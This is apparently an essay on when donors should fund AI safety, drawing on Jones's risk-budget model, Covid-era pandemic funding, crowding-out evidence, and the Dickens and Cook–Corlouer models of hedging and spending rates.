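| Version | Average best budget, share of GDP | Draws where the best budget is zero | Draws where it is at least 1% of GDP |
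|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, counting only people alive now | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The same, plus a future population as large as today's | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, counting only people alive now | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. But in a third of the baseline draws, the risk is so small, or spending reduces it so little, that people should spend nothing.

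A simple test shows where the zeros come from. The first dollar is worth spending if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

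That 3 depends mostly on the ten-year period; with one year and the other numbers unchanged, it would be 0.3. A direct check with the same inputs is also less encouraging than the averages in the table. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person, far less than its cost of one year's GDP per person. Counting people in other countries, or many future generations, would raise the benefit enormously. But if we count only Americans alive today, the $100 billion figure has less support than it seems to.

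The gap between that figure and actual spending is also uncertain. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put worldwide safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, about a thousandth of Jones's $100 billion. Coefficient's article implies a much larger sum for that year. It says climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security, which would put the latter at $450 million to $750 million. Jones's figure is still about 130 to 220 times as large. Coefficient alone now expects to commit over $1 billion in a year, which narrows the gap to less than a hundredfold. But even a 10% yearly payout from the new AI fortunes would leave charitable funding below a tenth of the $100 billion.

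However, Jones's budget covers more than charity. It includes whatever governments and AI companies spend, and it could include the cost of developing AI more slowly, just as much of the Covid "spending" was lost output. If governments made companies delay a powerful model by several months, the cost might be billions of dollars, none of which would go to safety groups.

Another objection, from a reader of the forum summary, was that charities GiveWell recommends can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, while Jones's calculation uses $10 million per life. A project can therefore pass Jones's test and still be a poor choice for a donor who could buy malaria nets instead. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but said Jones was addressing policymakers, who already spend public money at Jones's rate.

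The crowding argument depends more on the shape of Jones's curve than on the total. On the baseline numbers, raising yearly spending from $1 billion to $10 billion would reduce the value of the next dollar by only about 0.2%, because both sums are tiny beside a $30 trillion economy. In that case, other people's money would give the engineer no reason to sell early. But Jones chose the curve to describe spending on the scale of whole percentage points of GDP, and it doesn't account for researchers solving the easiest problems first or for a shortage of trained people. If returns are logarithmic instead, the same increase would make the next dollar 90% less useful, even though the field would still be spending $90 billion a year less than Jones thinks it should.

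## What does pandemic funding show about early and late money?

AI has not yet transformed society, so nobody can check how fast safety money loses value when it does. Covid-19 offers a partial test, because experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, most governments accepted the danger within weeks in early 2020, and researchers have since traced much of the pandemic funding.

### Before the pandemic

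The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, was created in response to the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. Four expert reviews after that epidemic had called for a better way to develop such vaccines. CEPI launched in January 2017 with $460 million from the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. It needed $1 billion for its first five years and hoped to raise the remainder by the end of 2017 (CEPI, 2017). Devex's *CEPI, a year in* put the total at $625 million a year after the launch. The $375 million shortfall was little more than 1% of what the US government later spent on one type of Covid vaccine.

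CEPI began with vaccines against Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS. None of these caused the next pandemic, but MERS comes from a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid. CEPI had helped fund a MERS vaccine at the University of Oxford, and in 2020 the Oxford team used the same carrier virus for the Covid vaccine that AstraZeneca manufactured. Other funders had also paid to develop that method, so it is hard to say how much time CEPI's money saved.

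The record is clearer for mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions to make a piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) identified 205 scientists connected with the key inventions and searched for the public grants and contracts behind the work. They found $337 million of US government funding from 1985 to 2019, in 2022 dollars.

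Much of this research had to happen in order, which Ord called serial depth. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked for more than a decade before 2005, when they made mRNA that did not provoke violent inflammation. In 2013, researchers studying a common respiratory virus found that one of its proteins makes a better vaccine target in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. By 2016 they knew the corresponding shape in a human coronavirus, and in early 2020 they needed only weeks to work it out for the Covid virus. A billionaire who first took an interest in March 2020 could not have bought those years of work.

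The $337 million makes early money look more effective than it was, though, because it covers only work that led directly to successful inventions. Lalani and colleagues also found 603 indirectly related grants worth $5.9 billion. Counting them all would raise early spending to about $6.2 billion. A donor in 1995 could hardly have known that Karikó's project would matter more than hundreds of others, and the average early dollar did far less good than the money she received.

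### Emergency money

Once the pandemic began, the US government spent about 94 times as much on mRNA vaccines in 27 months as Lalani and colleagues traced to the previous 35 years.

| US government spending on mRNA vaccines | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research and development, 1985–2019 | $337 million |
| Clinical trials, January 2020 to March 2022 | $2.3 billion |
| Manufacturing and basic research, same period | $108 million |
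| Buying doses, same period | $29.2 billion |

The money also came quickly. President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, on 15 May 2020. Five months later, the programme had awarded contracts for six vaccines. It had committed at least $10 billion, and the contracts could be worth $18 billion or more (Congressional Research Service, 2020). *The Funding*, by the US government's auditor (GAO), puts the commitments at $20 billion or more by mid-March 2021.

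Some of that money saved time. The government paid companies to prepare their factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked (WGCU, 2021). If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost what it spent on that factory, but a successful vaccine could reach people months sooner. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies also overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020. Money could not remove every delay, and Pfizer kept lowering its estimates of how many doses it could deliver.

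This late spending did a lot of good. The government ordered 2 billion doses at an average of about $15 each, and researchers estimate that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented 20 million deaths in their first year. A dollar for vaccines was therefore far more useful in late 2020 than in 2018, when there was no Covid vaccine to buy. In the formula, the need factor for buying vaccines was huge.

A private donor would have struggled to make much difference once the pandemic began. A gift of $10 million would have paid for fewer than 700,000 of the 2 billion vaccine doses, and the government would probably have bought those anyway. Before 2020, the same gift would have added 3% to the early research funding that Lalani and colleagues traced.

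Donors did better with work that governments were too slow to fund. In March 2020, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen noticed that scientists were waiting to hear whether they could use their federal grants for Covid research. According to Fortune (2023), Collison and Cowen worried that the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, was moving too slowly, and came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute call.

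Fast Grants received 4,000 serious applications in its first week, according to the founders' account, *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z). The founders began handing out millions of dollars within days. Over the year they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 each. They could start about ten days after having the idea partly because Cowen already had the staff and systems of another grant programme, Emergent Ventures. A donor with the same money but no such programme would have taken longer to start.

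Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2021) quotes a survey in which 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it sped up their work by a few months. Scientists have reason to flatter a funder, and some might have found money elsewhere later. The case of SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test from Yale, is harder to dismiss. Its team could not get money in time from their own School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion. A good project could still be short of a few hundred thousand dollars while governments were spending billions.

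### Panic and neglect

Three years before Covid, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) described how funding for epidemics rises and falls. The report came from the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a group of health and finance experts that the World Bank set up after Ebola. During a serious outbreak, governments spend heavily. When news coverage fades, they stop paying for laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans, so they are unprepared for the next outbreak.

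Peter Sands, who chaired the group, explained in the preface why such work loses out to other spending: "the mark of success is that nothing happens". A health minister can show voters a new hospital but not an epidemic that never started. The group thought better preparation might cost less than $1 per person a year in countries with a reasonably good health system. Yet when the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) announced the findings, only three countries (Tanzania, Pakistan and Eritrea) had worked out what their plans would cost.

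*Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* lets readers follow the cycle in foreign aid, the money that richer countries and charities give to poorer countries. The figures up to 2017 come from an earlier study it cites, which may have counted somewhat different projects.

| Year | Aid for pandemic preparedness | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $180 million | Before the West African Ebola epidemic |
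| 2015 | $1.01 billion | During the epidemic |
| 2017 | $480 million | After it |
| 2019 | $477 million | Before Covid |
| 2020 | $1.05 billion | First year of Covid |
| 2021 | $787 million (preliminary) | Second year of Covid |

Aid for preparedness fell by about half within two years of its Ebola peak, but it was still more than twice its 2013 level, so some of the increase lasted. With Covid, it began to fall even sooner, while the pandemic was still killing people. Donors gave $16 billion for the Covid response in 2020 and $21.8 billion in 2021, so nearly all the new money went to the response rather than to preparedness.

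Total pandemic aid in 2020 was a poor measure of how crowded preparedness was, because most of it went to the Covid response. Aid for preparedness and the Covid response together was about 36 times as large as preparedness aid had been in 2019, while preparedness aid alone had only a little more than doubled. With logarithmic returns and no change in need, another dollar would have been worth 3% of its earlier value based on the total, but 45% based on preparedness aid alone. A similar split is possible in AI safety, where governments may respond to an incident by funding cyberdefence while research on how to control AI systems gets little.

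Health aid in general had fallen sharply by the mid-2020s. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quotes an estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025, less than half the 2021 peak and the lowest level in over 15 years, and a forecast of $36.2 billion for 2030. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (June 2026) put health aid 63% below its 2022 peak and projected that major donors would continue their cuts until at least 2028.

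These totals include money for HIV, malaria and much else, so preparedness may have done better or worse than average. Fading memory also explains only part of the decline. Think Global Health (2025) attributes most of the 21% fall between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, which cut its health aid by 67% after the Trump administration turned against foreign aid. Even research on the vaccines that worked is at risk. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that growing scrutiny of American grants could threaten decades of progress.

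The cycle suggests that donors could also give after the alarm has passed, rather than now or when the risk becomes widely recognized. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar for preparedness was worth about twice as much in 2017 as in 2015, because other funding had fallen by half. Preparedness was still needed, since Covid was less than three years away. A patient donor could have held back during the Ebola rush and then kept a good laboratory open when its emergency grants ran out.

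### When government grants displace donations

New public money can also reduce private giving, and economists have tried to measure by how much. The usual theory is that people give less to a charity when the government gives it more, because their taxes already support it. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tested another explanation, that a charity with a new grant stops asking people for money.

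Andreoni and Payne used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities working in housing, food, crime prevention and other social services. Simply comparing grants with donations would have misled them, because changes in local need can affect both. After a hurricane, public grants and private gifts to a homeless shelter both go up, which makes it look as if grants attract donations. To isolate changes in grants that didn't come from local need, they used the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which affects how federal money flows to the state. To isolate changes in fundraising, they used each charity's debts and its spending on premises, assuming that donors rarely notice either.

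This gave them three estimates:

- Each extra dollar of government grants lowers private donations by about 76 cents.
- Each extra dollar of grants lowers the charity's spending on fundraising by about 14 cents.
- Each dollar spent on fundraising brings in about $5.64.

If a charity cuts fundraising by 14 cents for each grant dollar, and each fundraising dollar brings in $5.64, it loses about 80 cents of donations. That is slightly more than the whole fall in donations, so donors did not appear to be giving less on their own initiative. With a $10,000 grant, the charity loses $7,570 in donations and saves $1,410 on fundraising, so it ends up only $3,840 better off.

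The standard error on the 76-cent estimate implies a 95% range of roughly 18 cents to $1.34. The estimate also depends on the sample, falling to 55 cents without crime and legal charities and rising to $1.26 when environmental ones are added. Most earlier studies found little or no crowding out, although many did not correct for the hurricane problem. Grants probably displace some donations, but the 76-cent estimate is too uncertain to apply to AI safety.

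A similar drop in donations to AI safety would weaken the crowding argument. Suppose safety charities receive $1 billion a year from donors, and governments then add $1 billion in grants. If donations fell by 76 cents for each dollar of grants, total funding would rise to $1.24 billion instead of $2 billion. With logarithmic returns, the engineer's next dollar would keep about 80% of its value instead of 50%. But the fall in donations to one charity may overstate the fall across the field, because people who no longer hear from one safety group may give to another.

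Andreoni and Payne also suggest that a government could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations, since most of the loss came from charities fundraising less. A large private funder could set the same condition. Andreoni and Payne's study measured how government grants affect private donations, so it does not test the thermostat argument, in which a donor's gift leads companies or governments to do less.

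### How far AI resembles a pandemic

Covid strongly supports the premise that recognizing a danger brings money, but AI safety may attract it more slowly. In 2020, people were dying in every country, and governments knew roughly what they wanted to buy. They can't order a method for keeping advanced AI systems under control the way they ordered vaccines. AI also makes a great deal of money for investors, who therefore have reason to oppose the strictest precautions, whereas few businesses profited from the spread of the virus.

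The pandemic is also good evidence that early money can be unusually useful when it pays for research that has to be done in sequence, or for an organisation that can act immediately in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that any particular early grant will be that useful. CEPI's founders had seen several dangerous viruses cause outbreaks before they chose their targets, whereas AI safety researchers still disagree about what a catastrophe would look like.

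Pandemic funding is a weaker guide to whether new money for AI safety would last. Money for preparedness fades because outbreaks end. AI systems keep getting more capable, so governments may keep seeing incidents that remind them of the danger, and funding could grow with each one. But the political interest that followed ChatGPT faded within about two years, even though the technology kept improving.

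The largest difference between pandemics and AI is how much time there may be to prepare after an emergency. After Ebola, governments and foundations had time to create CEPI three years before Covid, so money raised in response to Ebola was early money for Covid. An AI accident could likewise bring early money for safety research if it happens several years before AI systems can take control. If the gap is only a few months, most of the money will arrive too late to train anyone or to finish research that depends on earlier results.

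## Should a donor spend now or keep holding AI assets?

Two models from 2022 quantify this choice. Michael Dickens's model compares AI shares with a diversified portfolio for donors who have already decided to keep some money invested. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how fast safety donors should spend to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Both models predate ChatGPT, and neither includes a wave of new donors.

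### Dickens's comparison of AI shares and a diversified portfolio

Dickens asks where the next dollar should go, given what all like-minded donors already own. In his main version, the value of that dollar is proportional to

b × W^(−γ)

Here b is the level of AI progress and W is the donors' combined wealth. The exponent γ plays the same role as η did for total funding. Dickens gives γ as 1.5 in one place and 2 in another, and 2 fits his results better. If γ is 2, doubling the donors' wealth cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter.

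Dickens explains why money should be worth more when AI moves faster by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AGI is far off, somebody else will probably draw the crucial idea later, so finding it today makes little difference. If AGI is close, few draws are left and each one matters more. He admits he more or less made this relationship up. But very fast progress could leave too little time to finish the necessary research, which would make another dollar worth less.

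In this model, the hedge helps only if AI progress is unpredictable. A steady pace, however fast, gives no reason to hedge. Dickens used several substitutes for AI progress to estimate how much it varies from year to year:

| Substitute for AI progress | Data | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of whole industries | 1973–2013 | 17.6% |
| Scores on AI benchmarks | 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
| AGI forecasts, differences between forecasters | Metaculus, 2022 | 8.9% |
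| AGI forecasts, changes over time | Metaculus, up to 2022 | 4.3% |

These percentages determine the need factor, u. If volatility is 20% a year and each year's surprise is independent of the last, there is about a one in six chance that after ten years AI will be so far ahead of expectations that a dollar is at least 1.9 times as useful as in the middle scenario. At 4% volatility, the figure is 1.13 times. Vollmer assumed a factor of ten between fast and slow progress, so much of their disagreement about hedging comes from this input.

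The decision also depends on how closely AI shares follow AI progress. A correlation of 1 means they always move together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across American industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns was about 0.2. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark scores, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15. Dickens expected at most about 0.3 from a simple basket of AI shares, and was 85% confident that nobody could get above 0.5 without accepting a lower return.

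Because the diversified portfolio is less volatile than AI shares, a donor can borrow to buy more of it without taking more risk overall, though most donors don't. Dickens assumed annual returns of 5% for a global mix of shares and bonds and 7% for AI shares, with a borrowing cost of 2%. If a donor borrows until each option has a volatility of 30%, every dollar of her own buys $3.33 of the global mix or $1.20 of AI shares. After interest, she would earn about 12% a year on her own money from the global mix and about 8% from AI shares.

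The 4-point gap overstates the advantage of the global mix, because it resembles what the donors already own more closely than AI shares do. On Dickens's inputs, this similarity costs it about 2.7 points. A simplified version of his comparison is then

yearly advantage of AI shares ≈ −4% + 2.7% + (correlation × volatility of AI progress × 30%)

With a correlation of 0.3 and AI progress volatility of 20%, the last term is 1.8%, so AI shares win by half a point. If volatility is 10%, they lose by 0.4 points. Dickens's full model gives similar thresholds:

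| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat the leveraged global mix |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation |

AI shares did worse when compared with a portfolio of stocks chosen for features such as a low price or recent gains. Dickens expected this portfolio to return 19% a year with borrowed money, and he found no plausible inputs that made hedging the better choice. Hedging also did worse in a version of his model where donors' wealth grows until AGI arrives. He gave a 70% chance that safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar, and a 60% chance that they should not buy extra AI shares for any reason.

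For the engineer, the result depends on whether she is willing to borrow. Dickens thought investors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because an unleveraged global mix earns less than AI shares. But she could also buy an ordinary stock index fund, which he expected to return about as much as AI shares. Borrowing can lead to large losses. A diversified portfolio leveraged to 30% volatility would have lost roughly 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008.

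The case for AI shares could improve if progress suddenly becomes much less predictable. Dickens said this holds only if the surge comes well before AGI, so that donors have time to collect their gains and turn them into safety work.

### Updating Dickens's inputs

Dickens's data end before AI became a large part of the stock market. When he wrote, companies like Google did much of the best AI research, but AI had little effect on their share prices. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose business is AI, so a correlation above 0.3 is more plausible. Nobody seems to have repeated his estimates with data from after ChatGPT. However, some of the largest recent moves in AI share prices had little to do with AI progress, which weakens the hedge. Nvidia, for example, fell after an election and jumped when its chief executive returned.

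Dickens's borrowing cost of 2% is out of date as well. The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds reached about 3% by August 2026, and lenders also want compensation for inflation. If borrowing cost just under 4% and all his expected returns stayed the same, the global mix would lose its 4-point lead. However, higher interest rates usually raise the expected returns on bonds, and perhaps on shares. If expected returns have risen as much as borrowing costs, the lead is still 4 points.

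Dickens's most outdated assumption is that almost no safety donor hedges against AI progress. He assumed that donors had half of their wealth in well-diversified investments and half in older holdings, such as founders' shares in their own companies. *AI stocks could crash* points out that many safety donors' wealth now rises and falls with AI stocks, in some cases by choice. If AI shares replaced the older holdings in Dickens's model, the 2.7 points in the formula would disappear, because AI shares would resemble the donors' wealth as much as the global mix does. At 20% volatility, AI shares would then need a correlation of about 0.67 to be the better investment, well above his upper limit of 0.5.

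New funders would weaken the hedge further. If other people's safety funding rises in proportion to AI progress and returns are logarithmic, the supply of money rises as much as the need for it, so the hedge adds nothing. If money loses value as quickly as Dickens assumed, the 1.8-point benefit becomes a 1.8-point loss. His model leaves out this effect because it includes only donors already committed to the cause.

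### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

Cook and Corlouer imagine that one funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence, and how much to keep invested. Research includes trained people as well as knowledge about how to make AI safe. Influence means control over how AI develops, whether through laws or through personal contacts at AI companies. With their preferred inputs, the three quantities change each year as follows:

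- money grows by rM − x_R − x_I
- research grows by x_R^0.3 − 0.03R
- influence grows by q × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M, R and I are the current amounts of money, research and influence. Invested money grows at rate r, and the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling one year's research budget produces 23% more new research. The value of an extra research dollar in that year falls with an η of 0.7, somewhat more slowly than under logarithmic returns.

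Without new spending, a funder loses half their influence in less than three years, for instance because the companies where they have contacts fall behind. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. The amount of influence a dollar buys, q, starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02. The model therefore includes one form of crowding, but in it newcomers only raise the price of influence and never help make AI safe.

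Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. They can partly replace each other, but a serious shortage of either one holds preparedness back. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the level of preparedness at which success and failure are equally likely, and l sets how steep the curve is. A little more preparation hardly helps at the bottom of the curve, where the world is far from ready, or at the top, where success is almost certain. An extra unit of preparedness does about 2.8 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 10% or 90%.

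Other people's work can therefore make a donor's contribution more valuable. If newcomers raise the chance of success from 10% to 50%, another unit of preparedness does 2.8 times as much good as before. Whether the next dollar also does more good depends on how much more a unit of preparedness costs by then.

The funder doesn't know when AGI will come, so the model averages the chance of success over all possible dates. It also discounts success by 2% a year, mainly because other catastrophes could make the work useless.

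### How quickly the model says to spend

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for different AGI dates and levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty mainly by the chance that AGI would go well if it arrived immediately: 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The best average spending between 2022 and 2030 was roughly this share of the funder's capital each year:

| Difficulty | AGI as likely as not by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
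|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Safety donors were actually spending an estimated 3% a year at most. The hard case produces both the highest and the lowest figure in the table because the S-curve starts flat. If AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part. If it is decades away, she can let her money grow until she has enough to get there.

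Every number in the table depends on guesses, and Cook sometimes spent no more than five minutes on an input. A later version drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values. The best constant rate across those draws was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few draws, but they suggest 35% is right only for someone who is fairly sure AGI is near.

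Ignoring investment growth, MacAskill's more recent suggestion that a large donor give 5% of her budget before the end of 2029 means spending about 1.5% a year from August 2026, while the 30% to 50% in the reply from Manifund means about 10% to 18% a year. The recommended rate is above 1.5% a year even in the cautious later version of the model.

Cook and Corlouer also published results for different amounts of starting money. Their standard case starts with $4 billion.

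| Money at the start | Chance of a good outcome (discounted) | Gain per extra $1 billion since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 9.2% | |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 7.9 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 4.9 points |
| $6 billion | 38.6% | 3.5 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.8 points |

Each extra billion does less good than the one before, but more money still helps a great deal. Going from $400 million to $4 billion adds 22.5 points, and going from $4 billion to $40 billion adds 35.1. The two gains would be equal if returns were logarithmic, so returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically across this range.

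### A warning before AGI

Cook and Corlouer's main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. They also considered a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money on last-minute work. If she can spend 10% of it over six months, her discounted chance of success is 36% higher than with no warning. If she can spend 20% over a year, it is 56% higher.

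In both cases, the best strategy in the model is to spend more before the warning comes, rather than keep more money for later. This is probably because Cook and Corlouer assumed that extra money would do little at the last minute, when they expected panic, secrecy at AI companies and a shortage of people with access to the right systems. Under their assumptions, ten times as much last-minute spending produces only 12% more research and 26% more influence, so a small reserve does most of the good that a large one could. Earlier work also helps the final effort, since doubling the existing research raises last-minute research output by 23%.

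Someone who expects AI labour to be plentiful just before AGI should reject those assumptions, because a large reserve would be much more valuable if money could buy thousands of capable AI researchers during the warning. Recognition is also unlikely to be as clear as this alarm. Nobody learned from the break-in at Hugging Face when AGI would arrive, so a donor who treated it as the final warning might have spent her reserve too soon.

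### Why neither model settles the crowding argument

Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model handles new donors badly, because money grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. They tried adding a stream of new funders and doubted it would change their advice much. But their model has a single funder who plans how to use all the money. One donor among many controls only her own money, which she can spend before the others arrive, as Kaufman proposed to do.

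They think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats research by outsiders. If universities, governments or AI companies did most of the necessary work anyway, it would hardly matter when the funder spent its money.

The new money could also be large compared with the model's starting total of $4 billion. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the global development think tank CGD, suggests that the AI boom could lead to $50 billion to $100 billion of philanthropic spending a year across all causes within a few years. The upper end is far above Berger's $40 billion. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would gain $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year.

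The recommended rates apply to the whole field, so a small donor should not just spend 10% of her own savings each year. If donors as a group are spending too slowly, she should generally give everything now, since she has too little money to close the gap alone. If they are spending too fast, she should keep everything invested.

Present spending looks too slow by this standard. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation, about $72 billion of existing AI wealth will eventually go to safety. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is only 1.4% of that. Including other funders would raise the percentage somewhat, but including Coefficient's own remaining capital would lower it. Most of the AI wealth can't be sold yet, which favours spending by people who can sell their shares today, provided they can find work that would lose value if delayed.

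### A donor who funds technical research

A donor might pay for better ways to monitor AI agents. AI companies need these methods too, and their spending on monitoring may grow as fast as their computing budgets.

Suppose that her AI shares double over the next two years while total spending on monitoring quadruples, and that experiments become 1.5 times as informative because researchers can study more dangerous systems. With logarithmic returns, a dollar held until then does 2 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.75 times as much good as a dollar spent now. Companies may also become more likely to build whatever she would have paid for. If each donated dollar displaces 50 cents of company spending by then, compared with 20 cents today, the figure falls to 0.47. If returns diminish more slowly, as in Cook and Corlouer's model for research (η = 0.7), the figure with this displacement is 0.71, which still favours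 spending now.

Spending now looks best for funding a method that companies have not yet adopted, or for training people who can later work anywhere. In these cases, a donor can make useful work happen sooner, even if a company would eventually have done it.

A donor has more reason to wait if the research cannot start yet, or if only the total amount of research before AGI matters, since in that second case newcomers give her no reason to hurry. If she keeps money invested, a diversified portfolio suits her better than AI shares, because companies' safety budgets are likely to be largest when AI shares do well. AI shares would be better only if competition led companies to neglect safety as AI advanced, so that the need for safety funding grew faster than the supply.

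### A donor who funds advocacy

*We need unhobbled donors*, an essay from May 2026, argues for giving early to advocacy. "Unhobbled" donors are people who will give quickly, support risky or controversial projects in public and do without a tax deduction. The essay's author works on AI safety communications and policy, so the advice would benefit the author's own field. The author is very confident that donors should give early but less sure how much difference it makes.

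The essay argues that whoever first defines a political issue influences everyone who joins the debate later, and that attention will become harder to win. It says that good projects often wait three to six months for large funders to decide, whereas individual donors can move quickly. Some recipients also need money from donors without ties to AI companies. The essay's example is METR, which evaluates AI models and can't accept grants from the OpenAI Foundation.

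The essay also gives the lack of money for advocacy as a reason to hurry, but this is a weaker argument. If lobbying is still just as short of money in three years, a donor whose shares double in the meantime would do twice as much good by waiting. Spending now is better only if each dollar would do less than half as much good by then.

A donation could plausibly lose value through waiting if it is meant for work with a deadline, such as preparing for the 2028 election. The same is true for a new organisation, because large funders will later choose mostly among groups that already exist. If a donor pays for a group's first year and Coefficient or Anthropic's employees later fund its expansion, she may direct far more money than she could have earned by holding her shares.

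A donor who wants to keep her AI shares, or can't sell them yet, can still give early. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. It also describes donor swaps, in which one person gives to AI safety now and another promises to support the first person's preferred cause later. Someone with locked-up AI shares could use a swap to get $100,000 to an advocacy group this year, but she would still owe the promised money if her shares collapsed.

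Established groups may need extra money during an alarm, which is a reason to keep some in reserve, but AI shares are a risky place to keep it. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are probably needed most in scenarios where AGI goes badly, and that AI shares are likely to collapse in those scenarios. It also offers the counterargument that when AI shares fall, the most likely reason is that AI has proved less powerful than expected, which would reduce the need for safety money.

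Which of these happens depends on the alarm. Suppose an alarm and continued calm are equally likely, and a dollar for advocacy is three times as useful in an alarm. Suppose also that AI shares lose half their value in an alarm and grow to 2.5 times their value otherwise, while a diversified portfolio grows to 1.5 times its value either way. Both investments have the same average return.

| Investment | Good per dollar held, alarm | Good per dollar held, calm | Average |
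|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Diversified portfolio | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In this example the diversified portfolio does 50% more good, because it still has money when politicians are willing to listen. The fall in AI shares after the November midterms shows that political pressure can produce such losses. But an alarm does not always hurt AI shares. *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that chip and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, but that Nvidia was worth more in late August than in October 2025. There is no evidence that the break-in caused the July losses.

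AI shares would suit the advocacy donor if she expected rapid AI progress to create demand for new laws while AI companies kept growing. Otherwise, she has good reason to fund new groups and time-sensitive work now, and to keep any money she is saving for a time of public alarm in diversified investments that she can sell within days.

### A donor who is saving to buy AI labour

A donor who plans to pay for research done by AI has the strongest reason to wait, because a dollar may buy much more of that work later. This alone doesn't justify holding AI shares, since she would also benefit from cheaper AI labour if she held cash. The shares help most if AI progress raises both their value and the price of the computing power she needs.

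Her money could also keep more of its value when other donors are spending heavily. If AI labour can do thousands of similar tests, the thousandth may be almost as useful as the first, so η could be low. Suppose her shares triple, a dollar buys four times as much useful work, and she has a 50% chance of getting access to suitable AI models in time. If other donors have increased spending on such work tenfold, holding does 0.6 times as much good as spending now under logarithmic returns (η = 1), but 1.9 times as much with η = 0.5. So her choice depends heavily on whether anyone has found safety work that AI can keep doing usefully on a large scale.

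*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that a team start with perhaps $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing power, and try to show that more spending produces more safety. If the evidence convinced both the team and the funder, a $14 million grant would follow, and then one of $108 million, possibly within a few months. The team and the funder would first have to agree on a measure of safety that AI agents could not easily game.

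With $1 million, the engineer could pay for a fifth of the first stage. If she waited and her shares rose tenfold, she could pay for only 9% of the last stage, which might never happen if nobody had paid for the first. A small donor can already fund a useful test, while a billionaire can't easily spend all her money on AI labour today. This may be one reason why Forethought, which favours saving by large philanthropists, considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

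Waiting for safety labour to become cheap is also dangerous. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research, which aims at more powerful AI, ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If so, AI companies could be close to much more dangerous systems by the time safety labour is cheap. AI shares would also probably rise most in fast scenarios, and *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that a long period of hiring controlled, human-level AI is less likely in those scenarios.

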